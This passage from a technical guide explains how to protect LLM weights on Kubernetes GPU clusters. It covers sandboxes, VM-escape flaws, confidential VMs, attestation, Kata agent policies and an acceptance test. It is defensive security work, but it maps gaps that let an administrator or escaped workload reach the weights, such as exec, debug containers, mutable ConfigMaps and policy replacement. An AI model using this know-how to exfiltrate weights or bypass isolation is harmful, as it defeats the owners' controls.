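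| Restricted pods | Many kernel and runtime exploits | Copy Fail and similar flaws, some start-up flaws | Some images need rebuilding to run as non-root |
| gVisor | Most attacks on the node's kernel | GPU driver flaws, faults in containerd before start-up | Compatibility work, slower system calls |
| Kata with GPU passthrough | Most attacks on the node's kernel and its GPU driver | Flaws in the virtual machine software and the host's network code | Whole GPUs per pod, reserved memory, slower starts |

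Dedicated nodes give the best protection against a neighbouring pod because they work even against undiscovered flaws. An operator puts a taint on the serving nodes, which keeps out pods whose manifests don't tolerate it. Anyone who can create a pod can add that toleration, so an admission rule should reject pods that have it outside the "inference" namespace. Kubernetes recommends the same separation for pods with powerful tokens, particularly where neighbouring pods don't meet the Restricted standard.

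gVisor answers most of a container's system calls itself, so a flaw in the node's kernel is much harder to reach. But it passes GPU calls on to the node's NVIDIA driver, so a flaw in the driver may still be exploitable. It also supports only certain driver versions, so the operator has to coordinate gVisor and driver updates. On GKE, gVisor needs its own group of nodes because the cluster's default group can't use it, according to Tenable's *5.10.3 Consider GKE Sandbox for running untrusted workloads*.

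Kata Containers starts each pod in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. With GPU passthrough, the virtual machine controls a whole GPU directly, and the driver runs inside the virtual machine instead of on the node. This puts the node's GPU driver and most of the toolkit's work out of the attacker's reach. But a node set up for passthrough generally can't offer its GPUs to ordinary containers at the same time, so the operator has to decide in advance how many nodes to convert.

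Neither sandbox should slow GPU calculations much, since those happen outside the container's kernel. Startup, file reads and transfers between host and GPU memory are more likely to slow down. An engineer should time a complete model load as well as measure tokens per second, because a slower start also delays recovery from a failure.

### Escapes from virtual machines

Virtual machines are a stronger boundary than containers, but they failed several times in 2026. In Kata, CVE-2026-47243 let root in a container create a link on the node and use it to run code there as root. OpenNET's *Уязвимость в Kata Containers, позволяющая обойти изоляцию контейнера*, a Russian-language report, traces the flaw to the service that shares files between the node and the virtual machine. The flaw affected only the newer of Kata's two runtimes, and version 3.31.0 fixed it.

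PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999) is a broader flaw in how the host's Linux kernel processes network packets from a virtual machine. A malformed packet could make the kernel read and write memory outside the packet. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* describes a full escape from Firecracker, AWS's software for running small virtual machines. The researcher ran Firecracker as root and without its usual confinement, so an attacker could do less on a properly configured host. AWS said its services weren't affected.

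Kata normally uses the same kind of virtual network device, so operators should assume their Kata hosts are exposed until they run a fixed kernel. The fix entered the main kernel on 14 October, according to Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape*. Gerke's *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel* lists the fixed stable versions, including 6.6.159, 6.12.113 and 6.18.57, and notes that a more thorough check of incoming packets is still to come.

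Januscape (CVE-2026-53359) depends on nested virtualization, which lets one virtual machine run another. SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape* explains that most standard deployments never use the faulty code. On bare-metal nodes, the operator can turn nested virtualization off. On nodes that are cloud virtual machines, Kata can't run without it, so the operator depends on the provider to patch the host.

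Kata is still a reasonable choice despite these flaws, because it exposes fewer host functions to attack than an ordinary container, which exposes the whole kernel. Because of the flaws, though, a sandbox needs updates as promptly as everything else on the node.

### Which pod to sandbox, and who can undo it

A sandbox protects the node from the program inside it much more than it protects that program from the node. If a batch job escapes from an ordinary container and becomes root on the node, it can read the memory of a Kata virtual machine that holds a model server, because that memory belongs to a process on the node. An operator who can sandbox only one of the two should therefore choose the batch job. Sandboxing the model server is still useful if the operator fears that an attacker will take over the server and move on to the node, but it won't keep the weights from that attacker.

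The pod's manifest selects the sandbox by naming a runtime class. Without an admission rule that requires the class, the author of a batch job can leave it out and get an ordinary container. A cluster administrator can change that rule, redefine the class to point to the ordinary runtime, or start a privileged pod on the inference server's node. Root on the node can bypass the sandbox. Dedicated nodes have the same weakness, because an administrator can place any pod on them. All five defences protect the weights from neighbouring workloads but not from an administrator who chooses the runtime.

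### Batch jobs on the example cluster

Suppose researchers in the example run batch jobs on the cluster's idle GPUs, in the "batch" namespace. The table compares jobs that may run on any node with jobs that may run only on the 4 nodes without a model server.

| Event | Jobs share the 16 serving nodes | Jobs run only on the other 4 |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker takes over a model server | Loses the weights | Loses the weights |
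| A batch job becomes root on a serving node | Loses the weights | Does not occur |
| A batch job becomes root on one of the other 4 nodes | Exposes tokens and files there | Exposes tokens and files there |
| A batch job plants a false image in the node's cache | The next server to start there may run it | No server uses that cache |
| An attacker steals a batch token with rights in "inference" | All 16 servers within reach | All 16 servers within reach |
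| Nodes where a single escape exposes the weights | 16 | 0 |

An attacker who escapes a container on any one of the 16 nodes can steal the model. Confining the jobs removes that risk, however quickly the company patches its kernels. The serving nodes still run 64 DaemonSet pods, 48 of them privileged, so the company must keep control of those images. It should also check the 4 batch nodes for weights cached during earlier tests and for DaemonSet tokens with rights over other nodes.

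The capacity lost depends on how many GPUs stand idle on the serving nodes. If each node has 8 GPUs and each server uses 2, sharing gives the researchers 128 GPUs, with 6 on each serving node and 8 on each of the others. Confining their jobs to the 4 nodes leaves them 32, a quarter of what they had. Many companies would refuse to give up that much capacity, and there would be strong pressure to allow supposedly temporary exceptions.

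The company can avoid most of the loss by moving the servers instead of the jobs. Four servers fit on one node, so all 16 fit on 4 nodes, and the researchers get the other 16 nodes, with the same 128 GPUs as before. The number of DaemonSet pods running next to a model server also falls from 64 to 16. But a failed node or a kernel update then takes down four servers at once instead of one. Keeping a fifth node free to take over those servers would still leave the researchers 120 GPUs.

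## Keeping the cluster administrator out with confidential VMs

Root on the node can read the memory of an ordinary Kata virtual machine, so a sandbox doesn't protect a model server from a cluster administrator. In a confidential VM, the processor encrypts the memory with a key that the node's software never receives. Root can still copy that memory but gets only ciphertext. Memory encryption alone would do little to protect the weights, because an administrator could start a confidential VM running her own software and have it load them. The design also needs a key service that releases the weights' decryption key only to approved software.

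The open-source project Confidential Containers (CoCo) combines both parts with Kata to give each pod its own confidential VM. Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Red Hat's OpenShift sandboxed containers also use Kata this way.

### How a confidential pod gets the key

The administrator's cluster still starts the pod. In NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, the model provider supplies a signed container image and encrypted weights, and the platform operator schedules the server onto nodes with confidential GPUs. Details vary between products, but a typical start has six steps:

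1. The container runtime asks Kata to start a VM. The processor measures it, which means that it computes a hash of the software the VM starts with, before the guest operating system runs.
2. An agent inside the VM downloads the server's image and checks its digest against a policy.
3. The pod creates a key pair in encrypted memory. The processor signs an attestation report that contains the measurement and a hash of the pod's public key, and the GPU produces evidence that it is in confidential mode.
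4. The key service checks that the signatures lead back to the hardware manufacturers, that the firmware is recent enough, and that the measurement, image and policy are on its approved list.
5. The service encrypts the decryption key to the pod's public key and sends it to the pod.
6. The server decrypts the weights in the VM's memory and copies them to the GPU over an encrypted link.

Attestation reports aren't secret, so an attacker could copy a valid one and present it from another machine. The public key in the report prevents the attacker from using the reply, because only the original VM holds the matching private key.

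The fourth step keeps the administrator out only if she doesn't control the key service. If the service runs as an ordinary pod in the same cluster, she can change its list of approved values or read its memory. Red Hat's *Deploying confidential containers on IBM Z and IBM LinuxONE bare-metal servers* requires customers to install the company's key service, Trustee, on a cluster in a trusted environment. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* puts a separate "key-release authority" in charge of the approved values and release rules, and by default that authority doesn't administer Kubernetes or the nodes.

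C8s, the design by Asad and colleagues, places a key broker inside the cluster, in its own confidential VM. By default, the broker forwards each request to a service that the model's owner runs. That service checks the attestation report again and encrypts the key to the pod, so the broker handles only ciphertext. For key services that can't encrypt to an arbitrary public key, C8s has a fallback that passes the plaintext key through the broker's memory, where an attacker who controls the broker could read it. A model owner should therefore use the default if possible.

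In C8s, an operator signs the list of approved images. An administrator who holds that signing key can approve an image that copies the weights out. The broker will accept the image, and only the owner's service could still refuse. In the example cluster, the signing key belongs with the separate group that runs the key service. The C8s paper names the broker as the signer of the final list that the nodes use in one section and the build system in another, so a buyer should ask who holds each key.

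### What the administrator can still do

A cluster administrator can stop the service by deleting the pod, blocking its network or refusing to schedule it. Under NVIDIA's threat model, the platform operator is trusted to keep the service available, and C8s also excludes denial of service from its guarantees.

The administrator can also misroute traffic by pointing the server's network name at a different pod. This doesn't expose the weights, but a fake server would receive users' prompts unless the client or a gateway checks attestation first. C8s includes a gateway that forwards requests only to pods whose certificates depend on a successful attestation.

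If the company fixes a flaw in its model server but leaves the old image on the approved list, the administrator can redeploy the old version, wait for it to receive the key, and attack it over the network. The key service should therefore remove each version from the approved list soon after its replacement works. Engineers then can't roll back unless someone approves the old version again.

### A boundary around the node or the pod

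C8s can put the confidential boundary around a whole node or around each pod. Asad and colleagues describe their own company's product and report no measurements or attack tests, so their comparison is an engineering argument rather than evidence of performance, though most of it follows from how the hardware works.

| | Boundary around the node | Boundary around the pod |
|---|---|---|
| Separation between pods | Shared kernel | Separate VMs |
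| Root on the worker node | Inside the boundary | Outside the boundary |
| GPUs | Pods on a node can share them | Each pod needs whole GPUs or whole hardware partitions |
| Start-up | Seconds, plus the image download | Adds a VM boot, or tens of seconds if a cloud provider creates the VM |
| Extra memory | Low | A few hundred megabytes per pod |
| Managed clusters | Need confidential nodes | Can use a separate cloud VM for each pod, even if the nodes have no such hardware |

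A boundary around the node keeps out the cloud provider's host software but does not by itself keep out the cluster administrator. The kubelet, the container runtime and every pod on the node run inside the same VM and share its kernel. A privileged pod can therefore read the model server's memory just as it could on an ordinary node. A company that buys confidential nodes still needs all the controls on pod settings, exec, the kubelet and root access.

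C8s adds a plug-in to each confidential node that blocks any container whose image isn't on the signed list. As the paper describes it, the plug-in checks the image's digest but not the command, the environment variables or the pod's settings. An administrator might therefore be able to start an approved image that contains a Python interpreter, using her own command and pod settings that expose the node's other processes.

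Exec is a second gap because it starts a process in an existing container, so a check on new containers doesn't catch it. Asad and colleagues write that a compromised control plane can only deny service, but their list of control-plane attacks doesn't include exec. An operator who chooses the node boundary should assume that exec works until a test shows that it is blocked.

A competing design puts more of these checks on the node. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack*, run several pods in one confidential VM with a modified kubelet, which refuses exec, attach, logs and port-forward by default. Once its system software is in place, the node permanently rejects new pods that are privileged or use hostPID or hostPath. A workload can turn exec back on with an annotation. The paper doesn't list annotations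 among the pod fields used to compute the attested digest, so a reviewer should check whether the attestation would reveal this change.

Wang and colleagues, who work at OPPO and Phala, present their design as a lower-overhead alternative to CoCo. They put CoCo's memory overhead at about 2 GB per pod, well above the estimate for C8s, and calculate that a 64 GB host can run only about 30 such pods. That matters for a cluster with many small services, but either figure is negligible for a model server with 140 GB of weights.

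The limit on GPU sharing also has little effect in the example. A GPU in confidential mode belongs to one VM, but each model server already needs at least two whole GPUs. The limit would have a much greater effect on a company that runs several small models on one GPU, and such a company might accept a shared kernel so that the models can keep sharing the GPU.

The pod boundary suits the example better because 48 privileged GPU-support pods run next to the model servers. A boundary around the node would include all 48, while a boundary around the pod keeps them outside, so even root in one of them can't decrypt the server's memory. With the pod boundary, the GPU driver runs inside the server's VM, so the company has to include it in the measured software and update it there.

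### How exec gets into an encrypted VM

Encryption shields the VM's memory from the host but doesn't isolate processes inside the VM from each other, and Kubernetes has a legitimate way to start a process there. When someone uses `kubectl exec` on a Kata pod, Kata passes the request into the VM as an `ExecProcessRequest`, and the Kata agent there starts the command. The new process has the same access to the weights and the GPU as it would in an ordinary container.

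The agent can't rely on checks made earlier along this route. Red Hat's *Kata agent policy support for CoCo* explains that CoCo treats every component on the host as untrusted, including the part of Kata that sends these requests. The agent therefore needs its own policy, a file that determines which requests it accepts and with which parameters. The sample policy in Red Hat's IBM Z manual shows what such a file has to cover:

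| Request to the agent | What it does | Red Hat's sample policy |
|---|---|---|
| ExecProcessRequest | Starts a process in a running container | Refuses all but one command |
| ReadStreamRequest | Reads a container's output, including its logs | Refuses |
| WriteStreamRequest | Sends input to a container | Refuses |
| SetPolicyRequest | Replaces the policy | Refuses |
| CreateContainerRequest | Adds a container to the VM | Allows |
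| CopyFileRequest | Copies a file into the VM | Allows |
| SetGuestDateTimeRequest | Sets the VM's clock | Allows |

Red Hat tells customers not to use a permissive policy in production and calls disabling ExecProcessRequest the minimum requirement. That isn't enough to protect model weights, because a debug container reaches the agent as a new container and a ban on exec doesn't stop it. *Characterizing Trust Boundary Vulnerabilities in TEE Container Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier attack on CoCo in which a malicious container joined the victim's VM, read the other container's memory and copied it to the host.

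Red Hat's sample can also optionally require signatures on container images, but a correctly signed image may still contain a shell. Contrast is stricter. According to Edgeless Systems' *Policies*, Contrast's command-line tool reads the Kubernetes manifests and writes a policy that lists each container's image digest, permitted arguments and environment variables. The agent should then refuse a debug container from any other image. Edgeless Systems doesn't list debug containers among its guarantees, so an engineer should test this.

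Red Hat's sample allows one command, which fetches a harmless status value from the key service so that an engineer can confirm that attestation works. confidential-devhub's *Custom initdata*, a workshop for the same product, adds a command that fetches an example secret. In production, a command like that could print the decryption key on the administrator's screen. Red Hat's sample also checks only the command's arguments, but the host can send environment variables with an exec request, and some of these change how a program behaves. A production policy for a model server should allow no commands.

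An operator can't simply refuse CopyFileRequest as well. Red Hat's *Implement 'Secure by Default' Kata Agent Policy for all CoCo Deployments* explains that basic pod functions need it when the VM doesn't share a file system with the host. The policy can instead limit where files can be copied.

### How attestation binds the policy

The policy reaches the VM through the untrusted host, so the VM and the key service must both be able to detect whether it has been replaced. Contrast and recent versions of CoCo solve this with "initdata", a document that contains the policy and other start-up settings. An engineer attaches it to the pod as an annotation.

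Edgeless Systems describes the sequence for its product, Contrast. Kata hashes the document and starts the VM with that hash in a field of the processor's attestation report (HOSTDATA on AMD, MRCONFIGID on Intel). Inside the VM, a program checks the document against the hash in that field before giving the policy to the agent. Later, the pod presents its report to Contrast's coordinator, which checks the hash against a list of permitted documents before issuing a certificate.

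The administrator can now substitute a policy in two ways, but neither gives her the weights. If she changes the document and leaves the old hash in the field, the check inside the VM fails. If she changes both, the VM starts and may accept exec, but the pod never receives the key because the report contains an unknown hash.

The second case depends on the key service. A service that checks only the VM's kernel and firmware will release the key to a pod with any policy, because the policy isn't part of that measurement. This mistake is easy to miss, since the approved pod works normally and attestation appears to succeed. To prevent it, the release rules must list the permitted initdata hashes.

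Attestation describes only the policy the VM started with. If that policy allows SetPolicyRequest, the administrator can wait until the pod has the key and then replace the policy with a permissive one. Every approved policy must therefore disallow SetPolicyRequest.

The binding makes updates slower because each new server image needs a new policy, and the key service has to approve that policy's hash. Liu and colleagues criticise this rigidity because urgent security patches have to go through the same steps. Whoever generates the policy also has to be trustworthy. If the release pipeline writes both the policy and the approval, anyone who controls the pipeline can still reach the weights.

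### Which policy applies by default

The default agent policy depends on the product and version. Kata Containers' *how to use the kata agent policy* describes the default policy file in its guest image as very permissive because it allows every request to the agent. An operator who installs the open-source software without adding a policy should therefore expect exec to work.

Red Hat's default has changed several times:

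- Version 1.9.0 had a default policy that was supposed to disable exec, but Red Hat's *OSC 1.9.0*, a bug report, records that it didn't work.
- For version 1.10, Red Hat's *Update kata-agent policy docs for CoCo* changed the manual to call the default "permissive" and recommended a policy that refuses exec, log reading and policy changes.
- For version 1.11, the company marked its "Secure by Default" work as done. Under that plan, exec and logs fail on a new confidential pod unless the customer overrides the policy. The 1.11 manual for IBM Z still warns against the "default permissive" policy.

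The current default agent policy in Red Hat's product is probably restrictive, but the manual and the development record conflict. The version 1.12 manual, *Deploying confidential containers on bare-metal servers*, still describes the policy as an optional part of initdata, so a pod without one gets the installed version's default.

Red Hat's *Set permissible policy for non-CoCo via operator* describes a change that makes the installer give non-confidential pods a permissive policy, depending on a cluster-wide setting. A wrong setting might weaken the default policy for confidential pods.

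An engineer can avoid the question by writing an explicit policy for each model server and approving only that policy's hash. Red Hat's example needs testing before use, because Red Hat's *[Docs] Fix sample initidata file* records an unresolved fault in the sample file for version 1.11.

### Logs, mounts and environment variables

A policy that refuses ReadStreamRequest also disables `kubectl logs`, which the 12 developers in the example now depend on. The server can instead send its logs over an encrypted connection to a service that the developers can read. This works only after the server has started, so start-up failures become hard to diagnose. Red Hat's plan lets a developer override the policy for a failing pod. If that pod runs a model server, it should use a test model, because a policy that allows logs has a different hash and shouldn't receive the production key.

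The company could also approve log access for a well-understood server that keeps prompts and secrets out of its output.

Edgeless Systems documents several things that Contrast's policy doesn't check, and each one matters for some model servers:

| Blind spot | How it could affect a model server | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The host can leave out environment variables | The server starts without a variable that turns on authentication | Make the secure setting the default in the image |
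| The host can leave out containers or change their order | The server starts without the container that filters requests | Have the server refuse to start alone |
| Volumes other than the container's root have no integrity check | The administrator changes a script or plug-in that the server loads from a volume | Put all code in the image, and verify other files |

The last row is the most serious. A server that reads its start-up script from a ConfigMap will run whatever the administrator writes there, inside the VM and with access to the key, without any change to the image digest or the policy's hash. The same applies to model repositories that store Python code next to the weights. The encrypted weights also need protection against changes, so the company should use an encryption method that detects altered data. Red Hat's *New features and enhancements* for version 1.12 describes new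 storage volumes that the confidential pod encrypts and decrypts itself, which give the server somewhere to cache weights on disk.

The policy can also leak secrets because it is part of the pod's annotations, which anyone who can "get" or "list" pods can read. Edgeless Systems warns that the policy may include the values of environment variables that come from Kubernetes Secrets. In the example, the built-in view role lets the 12 developers read pods but not Secrets, so they could all read a password stored in such a variable. The server should instead fetch its secrets from the key service after attestation.

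### What the study of four container systems found

Liu and colleagues ran the broadest test of such systems, and the journal version of their study appeared in July 2026. They examined four systems that run unmodified applications in a trusted execution environment (TEE), the general term for this kind of hardware-protected memory. Gramine, Occlum and Mystikos use Intel's SGX, which protects a single process. CoCo protects a whole VM, and they ran version 0.11.0 on both AMD and Intel processors.

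Their tool, TBouncer, has one part inside the protected environment and one on the host. The inside part makes system calls while the outside part watches the requests and sends back malformed replies, as a hostile host might. Together with a review of storage and orchestration, this work led to six attack vectors, twelve new bugs and three CVEs. Most of the bugs were in the SGX systems:

| System | Hardware protection | New bugs | CVEs | Main findings |
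|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlum | SGX | 8 | 1 | Faulty system calls, replay of old file contents |
| Mystikos | SGX | 2 | 0 | Crashes from memory limits, an unencrypted file system |
| Gramine | SGX | 1 | 1 | Semaphores in unprotected memory, replay of old file contents |
| CoCo | Confidential VM | 1 | 1 | An unverified mount, a flaw in a network driver |

The SGX systems reimplement much of Linux inside the protected process, and many of their bugs are in that reimplemented code. A confidential VM runs a real Linux kernel, so those bugs are weak evidence about the security of a model server in CoCo. But CoCo's lower bug count doesn't prove that it is safer, because its large guest kernel has to handle hostile input from the host.

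In the CVE for CoCo, a network driver in the guest didn't check a length that the virtual device supplied, so a malicious host could make the driver access memory outside the intended range. Updating the guest kernel fixes a flaw like this, but it also changes the kernel's measurement, so the key service has to approve the new one. The key service should then stop accepting the old measurement, because otherwise the administrator can keep using the vulnerable kernel.

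CoCo's other bug let a host see and change the contents of an encrypted container image by mounting it into the VM, where the guest decrypted it. Liu and colleagues recommend that the agent verify mounted resources and that the attestation evidence cover them.

The researchers also report that the host can use `kubectl exec` to run arbitrary commands in these systems and `kubectl logs` to collect debugging information. Kata's permissive default allows this, and the finding is a strong argument against that default. It doesn't show that exec can get past a correctly bound policy, because the paper doesn't report a test in which a restrictive policy failed to stop exec. Contrast's policy prohibits additional processes, and the paper discusses an attested execution policy as a remedy.

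Even some restrictive policies, such as Red Hat's sample, let the host set the VM's time. An administrator may therefore be able to make an expired certificate look valid, so the key service should check expiry against its own clock.

### Side channels, physical access and flawed server code

The host of a confidential VM can still observe some effects of a program's behaviour, such as cache timing and the order in which the VM uses memory pages. Asad and colleagues exclude these side channels from their threat model. Copying 140 GB of weights through them would probably be impractical, but a decryption key is only a few dozen bytes long, so the code that handles it should use a cryptographic library designed to resist timing attacks.

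Physical access is a more direct threat. Asad and colleagues cite three recent attacks: BadRAM (2024), Battering RAM (2025) and TEE.fail (2025). BadRAM and Battering RAM make two memory addresses refer to the same physical memory, and Battering RAM does so with a cheap device on the memory connection. TEE.fail intercepts traffic on the memory bus of newer DDR5 systems. C8s doesn't defend against any of these attacks and assumes the hardware owner won't attempt them. On a public cloud, the hardware owner is usually also the operator of the host software, whom C8s treats as untrusted.

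If an attacker extracts one machine's key for signing attestation reports, she can forge a report for software running on another, unprotected computer. The key service would then send the decryption key to a machine whose memory she can read. The company can reduce this risk by accepting reports only from processors it has registered, but this doesn't help if the attacker has access to one of them.

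In the example, the company should therefore separate cluster administration from physical access, because an administrator who can also open the servers in the data centre remains a possible attacker. No software setting can replace ordinary measures such as cameras, locked racks and a rule that two people must be present.

Flaws in serving software such as Triton and vLLM are as dangerous in a confidential VM as outside one, because the server holds the decrypted weights inside the VM. NVIDIA's threat model excludes vulnerable inference code, malicious images from the model provider, and compromised administrators of the key service. The cluster administrator can exploit flaws in the server more easily than an outsider can, because she controls the network and can reach ports that the gateway normally blocks. The server should require authentication on every port, including those meant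 only for other pods.

### Measuring the cost on a GPU server

The main source of overhead is moving data between the processor and the GPU, not the GPU's calculations, because the data has to pass through encrypted buffers. A server that keeps all its weights in GPU memory sends relatively little data for each request, so it slows down less than one that moves part of the model or its working data back and forth to host memory.

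The slowdown from encryption is clearest when the server loads model weights. If the link copies weights at 20 GB per second without encryption and 5 GB per second with it, loading 140 GB takes 28 seconds instead of 7. These rates are hypothetical, but they show how a server can generate tokens only slightly more slowly and still take much longer to restart. Booting the VM, attesting it and decrypting the weights add to the delay.

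For models that need several GPUs, the link between the GPUs must also be checked, because it carries intermediate results for every token and its protection depends on the GPU generation and driver. Some systems may also require one VM to take all the GPUs in a machine. The example's servers use only two GPUs each, so on eight-GPU machines this could quadruple the number of GPUs they occupy.

The percentage slowdown from confidential mode measured on one GPU, driver and model doesn't reliably apply to another. The engineer should run the production model on the same hardware with confidential mode off and then on, using realistic prompt lengths and numbers of users. She should record tokens per second, the delay before the first token and the time from pod creation to the first response. The GPU-support pods on the node can't measure a GPU that a VM controls, so the company also needs to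 collect temperature and utilisation figures from inside the VM.

### An acceptance test for a confidential model server

The test needs a model and a decryption key that the company is willing to lose. An engineer with the cluster-admin role first starts the approved pod and confirms that it gets the key and answers requests. Without this step, a broken key service would make every later refusal look like a success.

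She then suspends the test cluster's admission rules that block exec and debug containers. Otherwise, the API server may refuse a request before it reaches the Kata agent, and the test won't show whether the agent would have refused it. She starts a new VM for each changed pod, because a running VM keeps any key it has already received.

| Attempt by the administrator | Required result |
|---|---|
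| Use exec in the server's container | The agent refuses |
| Add a debug container | The agent refuses |
| Read the server's logs | The agent refuses, unless the company has approved log access |
| Replace the policy of a running VM | The agent refuses |
| Change the image but keep the policy | The agent refuses the image |
| Change the image and write a matching policy | The VM may start, but the key service refuses the key |
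| Change the policy to allow exec | The VM may start, but the key service refuses the key |
| Change the policy document but keep the old hash | The check inside the VM fails, and the pod gets no key |
| Start the pod under the ordinary runtime class | The key service refuses the key |
| Turn off the GPU's confidential mode | The key service refuses the key |
| Deploy a withdrawn version of the server | The key service refuses the key |
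| Change a file in a mounted ConfigMap | The server runs no code from it |
| Leave out a security-related environment variable | The server stays secure or refuses to start |

Some of these attempts require root on the node, since Kata normally computes the hash correctly. The engineer should also repeat the exec attempt from the node through the container runtime, because an attacker with root there doesn't need the API server.

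As with the earlier exec test, she needs to identify which component refused each request, and she should test exec with a program she knows is in the image. When the key service refuses a key, its log should contain the value that didn't match. A network error would also leave the pod without a key, but the same pod might receive one the next day.

The company should rerun the test after every update to Kata, the guest image, the GPU driver or the key service's rules. A single exec attempt would have exposed the fault in Red Hat's version 1.9.0.
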